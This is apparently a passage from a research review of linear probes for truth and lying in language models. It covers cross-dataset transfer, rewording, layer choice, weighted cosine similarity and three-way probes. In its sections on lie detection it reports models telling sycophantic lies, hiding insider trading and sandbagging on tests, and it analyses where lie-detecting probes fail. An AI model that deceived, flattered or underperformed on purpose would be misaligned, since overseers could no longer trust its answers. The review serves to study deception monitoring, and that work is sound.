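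Probes that target the correctness of supplied answers also depend on the task. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) gave the model candidate answers instead of letting it write them. They computed a direction by averaging the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers over fifty questions. In Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the directions for school science questions, MMLU (a broad exam-style benchmark) and TruthfulQA had cosine similarities below 0.15 in absolute value. The science direction worked on related MMLU subjects but not on TruthfulQA.

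Armstrong and colleagues infer that models have separate notions of a correct answer. A simpler possible explanation is that people often repeat the wrong answers in TruthfulQA, but not most wrong answers to science questions. A probe direction that partly tracked how often people repeat an answer would improve accuracy on one dataset and reduce it on the other, as the poor-probe explanation predicts.

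### Forty-one datasets

A year before the Apple study, Liu, Chen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024). A hyperplane is the flat boundary that a linear probe draws between true and false. They started with the same problem, that probes trained on one dataset did poorly on others. A logistic regression trained on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA items but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. A difference-of-means probe fell from 77% to 51%.

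They suspected that a probe trained on one dataset learns patterns specific to that dataset, so they assembled 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. They trained on 41 and tested on the other eight, which covered three kinds of task absent from the training data (short-answer questions, summaries and sentence completion). The table compares the probe's average accuracy with that of asking the model whether the answer is correct.

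| Model | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | 69% | 70% | 65% |
| Llama-2-13B chat | 73% | 74% | 73% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 77% | 59% |

The variety of datasets mattered far more than the number of examples from each, and ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. This favours the poor-probe reading, because each new dataset rules out some of the misleading features a probe could otherwise rely on, while more examples from the same dataset don't.

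Transfer recovered only partly when Liu and colleagues added examples from the test datasets to the training mix. The accuracy of logistic regression on Llama-2-7B rose from 69% to 79%. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the best probe was only about a point better than asking the model. The wrong answers are also a concern because, for most of the tasks that require written text, GPT-4 wrote them, while the right ones came from the original datasets. A probe that recognised GPT-4's style would transfer well across such datasets without detecting truth. A classifier based only on wording, like Garg's, would have been a useful check for this.

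Several differences could explain why Azizian and colleagues found so much less transfer than Liu and colleagues. They trained on six tasks at a time, while Liu and colleagues trained on 41 datasets. They probed answers that the model had written itself, so differences in what makes a task hard could cause the probe to make errors. They also read one layer at a time, while Liu and colleagues combined attention heads chosen from across the model. The two papers' findings are also more similar than their titles suggest. Both groups found that a probe trained on other tasks usually does worse than one trained on the task itself, and Liu and colleagues were encouraged that it did much better than chance.

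*The Confidence Manifold* suggests that the cosine between two probe directions can be a poor guide to how a probe performs on a new dataset. Its directions for TruthfulQA and HaluEval had a cosine of only 0.08, which would imply an AUROC of about 0.5 for the TruthfulQA probe on HaluEval, but the AUROC fell as low as 0.18. A cosine ignores which features vary together in the activations. Such features can make scores along two nearly perpendicular directions correlated, so Ying and colleagues weight their similarity measure by covariance.

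A probe could read the relevant signal within each task, so these results don't suggest that the models lack stable beliefs. Poor probes explain much of the gap, but the models may still encode truth differently for different tasks. We can't rule that out until someone repeats the Apple experiment with many more tasks and with supplied statements.

### Typos, Yoda and French

Changing the task changes the subject, the format and the difficulty together. Rewording a sentence should leave its meaning alone, so belief ought to survive it. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, working at Meta's FAIR laboratory and the University of Zurich, altered true and false statements in several ways:

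- They introduced one to five typing errors.
- They inserted stray punctuation, as often as every five characters.
- They rearranged the sentence into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have").
- They translated it into French or Spanish by machine.

They also negated sentences and swapped the labels. They used ten models and four datasets. Unlike the researchers in most transfer studies, they trained a new probe on each altered version, to test whether true and false statements remained separable at all rather than whether an old direction still worked.

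To measure how unlike the training text a statement was, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as uncertain at each token as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely ones. In a model whose training text is public, statements with higher perplexity did tend to contain phrases that were rarer in that text (a correlation of −0.69).

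Probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences, but this fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarised each fall as a slope, with more negative numbers meaning a faster fall. Their main probe, a small neural network, had a slope of −0.43 on these sentences, −0.46 on TruthfulQA, −0.77 on OpenBookQA (science questions that need some reasoning) and −1.76 on MMLU. Across models, the slope on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences was steepest for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, at −1.53, and flattest for Gemma-3 4B, at −0.07.

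The results for MMLU topics, all from Llama 3.1 8B, show which knowledge held up:

| Topic | AUROC, original wording | Slope | Average sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 0.91 | −0.79 | 27 |
| US foreign policy | 0.85 | −0.61 | 22 |
| Sociology | 0.80 | −0.57 | 22 |
| Virology | 0.59 | −0.05 | 22 |
| High-school US history | 0.81 | −1.80 | 215 |
| High-school world history | 0.83 | −2.04 | 238 |
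| Professional medicine | 0.77 | −2.25 | 111 |

The probes for marketing, US foreign policy and sociology performed well at first and declined relatively little. Virology has the flattest slope in the table only because its probe hardly worked from the start. For the same reason, Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes. Gemma's flat slopes may need the same caution. The linear probe for Gemma-3 4B had a slope of 0.00, with no measurable error, on all four datasets. A probe that gave every statement the same score would produce the same result.

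Steep slopes are hard to interpret too. The slope is the loss for a given rise in perplexity, so if an alteration raises perplexity only slightly, even a moderate loss produces a steep slope. The history and medicine questions are long passages with low perplexity to begin with, so they may be less unusual than they look. Larger models also tend to have lower perplexity, which could account for part of the 70B model's poor result.

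Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is tied to the phrasing of their training text. Translation doesn't fit this well, because it did more damage than the small rise in perplexity would predict. Negation didn't damage the fresh probes, which agrees with the evidence that earlier failures on negated sentences came from the probes.

Because the probes were fresh, the study comes closer than most to testing whether a belief is absent. The models' own answers also became less accurate. When asked whether each statement was correct, Llama 3.1 8B did worse as perplexity rose, with a slope of −0.64. The probes alone therefore can't explain the decline in accuracy.

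But a model that misjudges a garbled sentence may have failed to understand it. Someone with poor French who can't judge a French sentence about Paris hasn't lost any beliefs about Paris. The one-state premise applies only where P matters, and P can't matter to a reader who doesn't recognise it. The researchers found that separability fell just as fast on questions the model had answered correctly, but the model had answered them in their original wording. A better test would be to ask the model to restore each damaged sentence and then judge it. If the model restored a sentence perfectly but still misjudged the damaged version, its belief would be fragile, whereas if it couldn't restore the sentence, the problem would be reading. The study shows that the models can't always apply what they know to damaged text, which is a much weaker claim than that they have no stable belief.

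Frozen probes can also fail after much smaller changes, such as rewording a question. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fitted an "honesty direction" on TruthfulQA questions in their original wording, then tested it on reworded versions of 106 others. In all five models, the AUROC fell from almost exactly 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59. Replacing a few words lowered it about as much as translating the question into another language and back. A direction this sensitive to synonyms was probably tracking the wording, so its failure is very little evidence about what the models believe.

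### Harder questions and deeper layers

Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and made the questions harder. Their factual statements are all about which country a city is in, so a model that knows each city's country has all the facts it needs. They also built arithmetic statements with one, two or three operations. They fitted a probe at every layer. The table gives results for some of the tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, when the model read each statement without instructions.

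| Example | How well a probe does, and where |
|---|---|
| "The city of Boston is in the United States." | Almost perfect from layer 8 |
| "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | Almost perfect by the middle layers |
| "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." | Improves late and peaks at an AUROC of about 0.8 |
| 37 + 15 = 52 | Improves suddenly, much later than for city facts |
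| (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Improves gradually, and its direction never settles |

With two cities, the model can check each one separately without counting. The drop came at three cities, and lengthening the list to five made little further difference.

Probes transferred poorly at the same point. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of about 0.6 on five-city lists, while one trained on five-city lists reached about 0.8, so the activations contained information that the transferred probe missed. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic scored about 0.65 on three-step arithmetic.

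The absent-belief reading is more plausible for harder questions than for new tasks or rewordings, but a missing belief of this kind wouldn't show that the model's other beliefs are unstable. The model had to process each statement in one pass, without writing anything down. Similarly, a person who glances at five city names has no belief about how many are German until she counts them, but her beliefs about Munich can still be stable. All four models in the study also have fewer than ten billion parameters, so the three-city limit may not apply to current leading models.

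Instructions also changed the directions. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. The new directions had a low cosine similarity with those for the plain statements but a high cosine similarity with those from differently worded questions. Probes trained on arithmetic now worked almost perfectly on simple city statements, though still not on the harder counting statements. A nonsense sentence of the same length ("Green table running bright.") changed the directions less and didn't improve transfer.

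One interpretation is that the question makes the model judge whether the statement is true, and that the model represents this judgment in the same way for sums and cities. A more mundane one is that, after "Answer:", the model is preparing to output "yes" or "no", and the probe detects the coming "yes". The second interpretation fits the finding that the directions stayed close to those for plain statements when the researchers kept the question but removed the word "Answer". Asking "Is the following incorrect?" would distinguish the two, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be "no".

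A probe can fail on a new task because its layer is too early for that task. Suppose a researcher finds that layer 12 works well for city facts and uses it for everything. At that layer, Llama-3.1-8B hasn't yet computed whether 37 + 15 is 52, so both the city probe and a new probe trained on arithmetic will fail on such sums. A probe some ten layers deeper would find the signal, but the researcher could mistake the failures at layer 12 for a missing belief, since even retraining didn't help.

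Reading a probe at too early a layer can also invert its scores, as happened with negated city statements. A change of format can shift the signal to different layers. Under the "Is the following correct?" prompt, the signal for arithmetic built gradually and peaked only in the last layers. Probes trained on plain sums lost the most performance on this format at the layers where plain sums first become readable, and the loss shrank in later layers.

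The choice of layer may also have affected the rewording results. Haller and colleagues picked the best of a handful of layers using the original sentences, then used the same layer for the altered ones. If a model needs a few more layers to process typos or Yoda's word order, some of the separability that seemed to be missing may have been present at later layers. Layer choice is less likely to explain the Apple results, which were similar at two depths. A failed probe should be treated as a sign of absent belief only if a refitted probe also fails at every layer and the model gets the answers wrong.

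## Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues propose the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis to explain why some probes transfer and others fail. Under this hypothesis, a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work for a single kind of statement to those that work for all kinds. A probe trained on one kind picks up a mixture of these directions. The near-orthogonal directions that Azizian and colleagues found across tasks could then exist alongside a general one.

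### The statements and the lies

The main model was Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model from Meta. The probes were logistic regressions on its layer 33 activations, averaged over all the tokens of a reply. Five of the datasets cover different kinds of truth.

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
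| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c. | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong. | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong. |

Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 600 true statements of each of the first four kinds, then made each one false by adding "not", changing a number or swapping in wrong information. "Not" therefore appears mostly in false statements, so a probe that detected negation would transfer fairly well among these four kinds. The 4,000 ethical items are a partial check on this, because "This is wrong" and "This is not wrong" can each be true or false, depending on the action.

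The sycophantic lies come from multiple-choice science questions. The model answered each question alone, then again after a user had introduced themselves as an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, and named an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, Ying and colleagues counted the new answer as a lie. They paired it with an honest case in which the same expert had named the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish the lie from the honest answer. Llama switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time.

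In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues label false statements as honest and true ones as lies. They also used three existing sets of lies that models told in pursuit of a goal, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
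|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | Either kind of lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| Everything together | Each set | About as high as that set's own probe |

Probes transferred well among all five kinds of truth, and each probe scored above 0.95 on the set it was trained on. Probes trained on the two kinds of lying therefore detected them easily, but probes trained on ordinary truths did not.

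### True statements that count as lies

Scores on the expectation-inverted set are hard to interpret because its true statements are labeled as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would rank every true statement above every false one and so have an AUROC of 0. A probe that perfectly tracked whether the model was saying what the user expected would have an AUROC of 1. The probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.55, so they did neither.

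A small extension of the formula for negation shows how this could happen. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let e be +1 in an ordinary chat and −1 when the user expects falsehoods. The honesty label is then τe. Suppose the activation, leaving out its average, is

h = τ a + τ e b

where a is a direction for literal truth and b a direction for the expected reply. In an ordinary chat the two always agree, so a difference-of-means probe learns a + b. When the user expects falsehoods, a statement labelled honest sits at b − a, and the probe gives it the score

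(a + b) · (b − a) = |b|² − |a|²

If the two directions are equally long, the score is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. The formula is too simple to explain the results fully, since it puts both directions of transfer on the same side of 0.5, while the measured AUROCs were 0.55 and 0.28. But it shows that a probe trained only on ordinary truths cannot separate the two signals.

The formula also shows why joint training has to cancel out literal truth. The best direction for ordinary statements is a + b and the best one for the inverted set is b − a, so their sum is 2b. The same conclusion holds without the formula, because any probe that gets both sets right by their labels must rank true statements above false ones in an ordinary chat and below them in the inverted one. The joint probe therefore can't be detecting literal truth, and Ying and colleagues' name for it, a domain-general truth direction,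 is misleading.

A probe might track compliance with instructions instead of truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested for this with questions such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. They put the right answer in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that tracked compliance would score the wrong answer higher. They built two similar tests, one for how likely the text was and one for what a character in the prompt believed. All eight earlier truth and lie probes they tried failed at least one of the three tests.

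### Flattery or persuasion

The failure on sycophantic lies may not be the probes' fault. Labeling these answers as lies assumes that the model still believes its original answer, but a physics professor's opinion on a physics question is evidence. If the model was persuaded, it wasn't lying, and a good belief probe should score its new answer as highly as a sincere one. That would give an AUROC of about 0.5, close to what the probes scored. The model also gave in more often when its original answer was wrong or when it was unsure, which is consistent with persuasion. Keeping only confident or only correct original answers made little difference to the probes' scores, but this doesn't rule out persuasion, since an expert's opinion could also change a confident answer.

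A probe trained on sycophantic lies can detect them, but it may detect only that the user's answer conflicts with the one the model would have given. This conflict exists whether or not the model then changes its mind, so the probe's success doesn't show which happened.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes two ways to tell flattery from persuasion. One is to attribute the wrong answer to a source other than the user. If the model follows that source as readily as it follows the user, at least part of its sycophancy is ordinary updating on what it reads. The other is to stop the user from seeing the reply, which should change the model's answers if it is only seeking approval.

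*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examines sycophancy in twelve open models. In each, the same few attention heads carried a signal that a statement was wrong, both when the model judged the statement on its own and when a user pressed it to agree. Silencing those heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its factual accuracy hardly changed (69% to 70%). The model had apparently been using the signal to avoid agreeing with wrong statements. The shared heads also suggest that factual errors and sycophancy have more in common inside a model than the AUROC of 0.55 implies. But if the model's accuracy doesn't depend on these heads, they can't be the main place where it determines what is true.

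Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base versions, which have only learned to predict text. Probes trained on the first four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 in the chat version of Llama-70B and 0.59 in that of Llama-8B. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training makes models represent sycophantic lies less like other untruths, and that this may be why chat models are more sycophantic.

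The change is clear in the Llama models, but it appeared in the Qwen models only with a stronger training penalty on large probe weights. The link to behaviour is weaker still. Pandey trained two models to be less sycophantic, which cut sycophancy by 46–93% without changing how well probes transferred.

### When two probes agree

Ying and colleagues explain the pattern of transfer by the angles between probes, but they measure those angles in an unusual way. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B, their similarity is

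cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations, a table of how much each number varies and how closely each pair of numbers varies together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The plain cosine is the same formula without Σ, so it weights every number in the activation equally.

Suppose an activation has two numbers that vary independently, the first with a variance of 81 and the second with a variance of 1. Probe A has the weights (1, 3) and probe B has (1, −3). The plain cosine is

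(1 × 1 − 3 × 3) / 10 = −0.8

so the probes seem to be nearly opposite. The weighted cosine is

(81 × 1 − 1 × 9) / (81 + 9) = 0.8

The probes differ on the second number but agree on the first, which determines most of the scores because the second varies so little.

Real activations are a more extreme case. In Llama-3.3-70B, each has 8,192 numbers, but nearly all the variation lies along fewer than 100 directions. Most pairs of probes had a plain cosine near zero, whether they transferred almost perfectly, as from definitional to empirical truth, or badly, as from sycophancy to definitional truth. A linear fit to the weighted cosines explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for plain cosines. Low plain cosines between tasks are therefore poor evidence that a model represents different kinds of truth separately.

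The link is close because both quantities depend on the same thing. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements in the new dataset, divided by the spread of the scores within each group. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, show that if the scores in each group follow a bell curve and the groups are equally large, then

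AUROC = Φ(s / √2) and cos_Σ ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The approximation holds when the dataset's own probe separates the groups very well. With s = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the weighted cosine 0.45. With s = 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. An AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a weighted cosine of only about 0.09.

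The same paper also found the relationship in gender classification and standard language tasks, with an R² of at least 0.93 throughout. The relationship holds for linear classifiers in general, so it isn't specific to truth. It also has limited use for prediction, because computing the weighted cosine requires a probe trained on the new dataset, and anyone with the labels to train that probe could test the old one directly.

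*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with the same Llama model and other sets of lies. The weighted cosine predicted the transfer of ordinary probes much better than the plain cosine did (an R² of 0.82 against 0.19). The correlation between a probe's scores and the true labels predicted transfer better still, at 0.93. When the new dataset's own probe is nearly perfect, its scores nearly match the labels, so the weighted cosine mostly measures how well the old probe works and can't explain why it works or fails.

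### Removing one direction at a time

To show that general and specific directions exist side by side, Ying and colleagues removed directions from the activations and looked at what was left. Their main procedure has five steps:

1. Fit a probe to all the datasets together and scale its direction v to a length of 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation h by computing h′ = h − (v · h)v.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains and remove its direction too, until there are five general directions at right angles to one another.
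4. Do the same for smaller groups of datasets, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth.
5. Fit a probe to each dataset alone, using only what is left.

The first general direction classified 85% to 100% of the items in each dataset correctly, with logical truth the lowest and insider trading the highest. The directions from the last step still worked well on their own datasets but were mostly near chance on the others, so Ying and colleagues count them as specific.

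In a separate experiment, Ying and colleagues looked for directions shared by some kinds of truth but not all. They used LEACE, a method that changes the activations as little as possible while making a chosen label impossible for any linear probe to read. After erasing one kind of truth, they fitted new probes to every dataset. When they erased definitional truth, for example, probes for it fell to chance. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, so none of those kinds depended entirely on what it shared with definitional truth. But these probes now transferred to some datasets and failed on others, depending on both the erased kind and the training kind. A calculation based on all these results attributed most of the truth-related information to directions shared by three to six datasets, and little to directions shared by all or used by only one.

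Overlap of this sort is plausible, but the specific directions may not be about truth at all. We would expect a quirk of wording, such as the way Gemini falsifies a logical statement, to produce a direction that separates the two halves of one dataset and works nowhere else. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that model-written statements may contain such cues. Classifiers given only the words, like Garg's, would show how much of the specific signal these cues could explain.

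### Found or assembled

Ying and colleagues are right that a failed transfer doesn't rule out a general direction, as earlier results on negation had shown. Their claim that success in joint training confirms a general direction is much less convincing.

In the earlier example of two contexts with unrelated signals, true statements sit at (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other, and joint training finds the direction (1, 1). Removing that direction, as in the procedure above, moves the true statements to (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). A new probe can still separate true from false within each context, but no single probe can do so in both. The procedure would therefore find one general direction and a specific one for each context, although the example contains no general signal. A probe trained on what remains in one context would give inverted readings in the other, but with ten datasets, as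 in this study, the inversion would be slight and easy to mistake for chance. Finding five general directions doesn't rule this out, because if a model had several signals for each dataset, several directions could be sums of unrelated signals, as (1, 1) is here.

For the five kinds of truth, there is better evidence than joint training. A probe trained only on definitional truths reached 0.99 on empirical ones. It had no empirical examples to build its direction from, so the two kinds must share a signal, though that signal could include negation or plausibility as well as truth. For the two kinds of lying, the only evidence for a general direction is the joint probe, which was trained on examples of both.

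A fairer test would be to train a probe on every kind but one and evaluate it on the kind left out. If joint training finds a general direction by averaging away the quirks of each dataset, a probe trained on everything except sycophancy should detect sycophantic lies. If it only adds up separate signals, the probe should be near chance on them. Success would support the idea of a general direction, provided the datasets didn't all share the same misleading cue. Failure would be less informative, since a wider mix might still have worked. Leaving out the expectation-inverted set would be especially useful, because an AUROC near 0 would mean that the probe tracked literal truth, and one near 1 that it tracked the expected reply.

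The closest existing results fall between the two outcomes. Liu and colleagues trained a probe on 41 datasets, and it reached about 70% accuracy on kinds of task that weren't in its training data. Al Zami and colleagues ran the test on six sets of lies and honest answers in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes averaged 0.98 on the set they were trained on, but those trained on one set averaged only 0.73 on the others. Training on five sets raised the average on the sixth to 0.85, recovering nearly half of the loss. Much of the remaining loss came from one set, in which the model denies knowing answers that it does know.

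Another approach keeps a single training set but limits which parts of the activations the probe can use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on lies told in role-play. They split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most, and looked for a few components that would let the probe transfer to other data.

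| Components available to the probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 19 chosen by a language model from descriptions | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| About 15 chosen with labels from the test task | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The probe's weights always came from the role-play data, so these probes couldn't have combined signals from two tasks. In the bottom row, the new task's labels still guided the choice of components. The choice in the middle row didn't depend on the new task. A language model read the examples at either end of each component and judged whether the contrast would carry over to other settings. For insider trading, this is good evidence that the original probe missed an available signal. For sandbagging, the gain without labels was small.

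Specialised probes may still work better in practice. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and tested them on ten sets of deceptive replies. The probe trained on a standard pair had an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the best single alternative and 0.80 when they used the best pair for each dataset. They chose the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results, which inflates the last figure, but the gap suggests that a general direction, if there is one, leaves out much of what distinguishes particular lies.

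### Pushing along each direction

A general direction would be a better candidate for belief if the model used it, which is Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth requirement. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

D = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

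They then pushed the activations at layer 15 towards the honest end of one direction at a time. Across 14 specific directions, this raised D by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered D by 0.07, which reduces those odds by about 7%. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered D even more.

The effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the right answer (about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general direction) and close to zero where it favoured the wrong answer. Steering therefore changed the model's confidence more than its choice. The specific directions helped mostly by making wrong answers less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but it raised the wrong answer's probability more.

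Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, like the assembled direction in the example above, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes. If they are right, the model tracks each kind of truth separately. The general direction would still be useful to researchers, but it would be a poor candidate for the model's belief, because beliefs are supposed to explain what a believer does, and a sum that only the researcher computes doesn't explain the model's answers.

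The experiment is too weak to establish this. All the effects are small, and a comparison with random pushes of the same size would show whether they are meaningful. As Ying and colleagues point out, the general direction came from a mix that included sycophancy, and it may have done worse on factual questions for that reason alone. The general and specific directions all came from probes, so Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the direction that classifies best is rarely the one that steers best can't explain why the specific ones did better.

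The task may be unsuitable. Pushing an activation towards "true" while the model is choosing an answer doesn't indicate which answer is true. A push that makes any answer seem more acceptable would raise the probability of both answers, as the general direction did. Marks and Tegmark avoided this problem by steering a model while it judged a finished statement. Repeating their experiment with the general direction, on kinds of statement left out of the direction's training data, would test discovery and use together.

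## Fictional and invented statements

Ying and colleagues label "Peter Pan can fly" as true, but it could just as well count as neither true nor false, since Peter Pan doesn't exist. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use such statements to test how stable a model's beliefs are. They group them with true statements, either in a probe's training labels or in a prompt, and count how many beliefs about the real world the model then seems to lose.

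### Beliefs that survive new information

Suppose we define a person's beliefs as whatever she considers more than 85% likely. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* describes two known drawbacks of such a rule: she can believe each of two claims without believing that both are true, and her beliefs can contradict one another. In a ten-ticket lottery with one winner, each ticket has a 90% chance of losing, so she would believe that each ticket will lose while knowing that one will win.

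Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, requires more than a high probability. If she believes X, then

P(X | Y) > r for every Y that her beliefs leave open

where r is a threshold of at least 1/2. Suppose her keys are in the kitchen with probability 0.5, in her coat in the hall with probability 0.4, and in the car with probability 0.1. "The keys are in the house" then has a probability of 0.9. If she learns that they aren't in the kitchen, it falls to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and if she learns instead that they aren't in her coat, it falls to 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. With r at 1/2, she can believe that the keys are in the house. "Ticket 1 will lose" also has a probability of 0.9, but it drops to 0.5 if she learns that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, so she can't believe that.

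Dies and colleagues devised a looser test that doesn't involve conditional probabilities. It keeps the idea that a belief should survive changes in what else counts as true, and applies it to changes that should make no difference. For example, "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" is about places that don't exist, so accepting it is no reason to doubt that Surat is in India. This should be an easy test to pass, so a belief that failed it would be very fragile, but one that passed might still not survive relevant evidence.

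### A probe with three answers

Their probe comes from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, who object that ordinary truth probes have to classify every statement as true or false. A model may have no information either way. If K is what the model learned in training, they call a statement

- true if P(statement | K) reaches some threshold;
- false if P(its negation | K) reaches a threshold;
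- neither if both probabilities fall short.

A two-way probe that outputs 0.5 doesn't distinguish a model that is unsure from a probe that can't read the activation.

To get statements that no model could have learned about, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated names that imitate the letter patterns of real ones and checked them against databases and web searches. One such statement is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Its "neither" label is debatable. Most cities are not in any given country, so a model could reasonably think the statement very unlikely, which would make it false by the definition above.

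The method fits three linear probes, each of which separates one class of statement (true, false or neither) from the rest, and combines their scores into three probabilities. It scores every token instead of only the last, because the signal in "The city of Riga is in Latvia" may be clearest at "Latvia". Training first finds the highest-scoring tokens in the part that completes the statement, then refits the probe on those. A calibration step then uses held-out statements to turn the scores into a set of plausible labels. If a statement gets both "true" and "neither", the probe can't distinguish between those labels for that statement.

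In 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, two-way probes often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, even when the calibration step let them abstain. The statements were about city locations, medical treatments or word definitions. The three-way probe did better on the subject it was trained on and transferred better to the other two.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the "true" and "false" directions were not opposites. The effective rank of the two directions would be 1 if they lay on a single line and 2 if they were at right angles. It averaged 1.93. They conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically.

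That conclusion doesn't follow, because each direction also has to separate its own class from the invented statements. Suppose true statements sit at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 2). Truth and falsehood are then perfectly symmetrical, and the second number only marks unfamiliar names. With equal numbers of each, the difference-of-means directions are

true against the rest: (1, 0) − (−0.5, 1) = (1.5, −1)

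false against the rest: (−1, 0) − (0.5, 1) = (−1.5, −1)

Their cosine is about −0.38, far from −1. The result shows that one line can't separate all three classes, which justifies the three-way probe. But the extra dimension could be familiarity, which Cheang and colleagues found to be prominent in activations, in which case the model could still have a single truth direction.

There is some evidence that models use the "true" direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activation after "The city of Riga is in" and compared the effects on the right continuation and a random one. The standardised difference was 0.44 for the three-way probe, 0.41 for Bürger and colleagues' method and 0.16 for the difference of means. But the measure ignores the sign of the effect, so it doesn't show that shifting towards "true" made the right continuation more likely.

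### Moving statements into the true group

Dies and colleagues used the same three subjects and 21 open models, with about 3 to 72 billion parameters. They added fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" and "Snozzberry is a type of berry", which probably appeared in the models' training data. The invented statements were designed to be unfamiliar. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average probability of the key words in the city statements was 0.25 for true statements, 0.18 for fictional ones and 0.02 for invented ones. To check that odd spelling didn't cause any effect, the researchers made two sets of invented statements, one imitating the letter pairs in real names and the other imitating those in fictional names.

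At first the probe learns to separate true statements from everything else. The researchers then move one group, such as the invented statements, to the "true" side of the training labels and fit the probe again. A retraction is a held-out true statement that the original probe accepted and the new one rejects:

retraction rate = statements retracted / true statements accepted at first

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two numbers, true statements average (2, 2), false ones (−2, 2) and invented ones (0, −2), and the groups are equally large. A difference-of-means probe with its cutoff halfway between the two sides accepts an activation (a, b) if

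3a + 2b > 3.5 when invented statements count as not true

3a − 2b > −3.5 when they count as true

"A violin is a string" is an awkward dictionary statement of the kind that models retracted. If its activation is (0, 2), it scores 4 on the original probe, which accepts it, and −4 on the new one, which rejects it. Both probes accept a typical true statement at (2, 2).

With the three-way probe's method, retractions were rare. These rates pool the counts from all 21 models.

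| Group moved to the "true" side | Cities | Medical treatments | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, spelled like real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Invented, spelled like fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| All fictional statements | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
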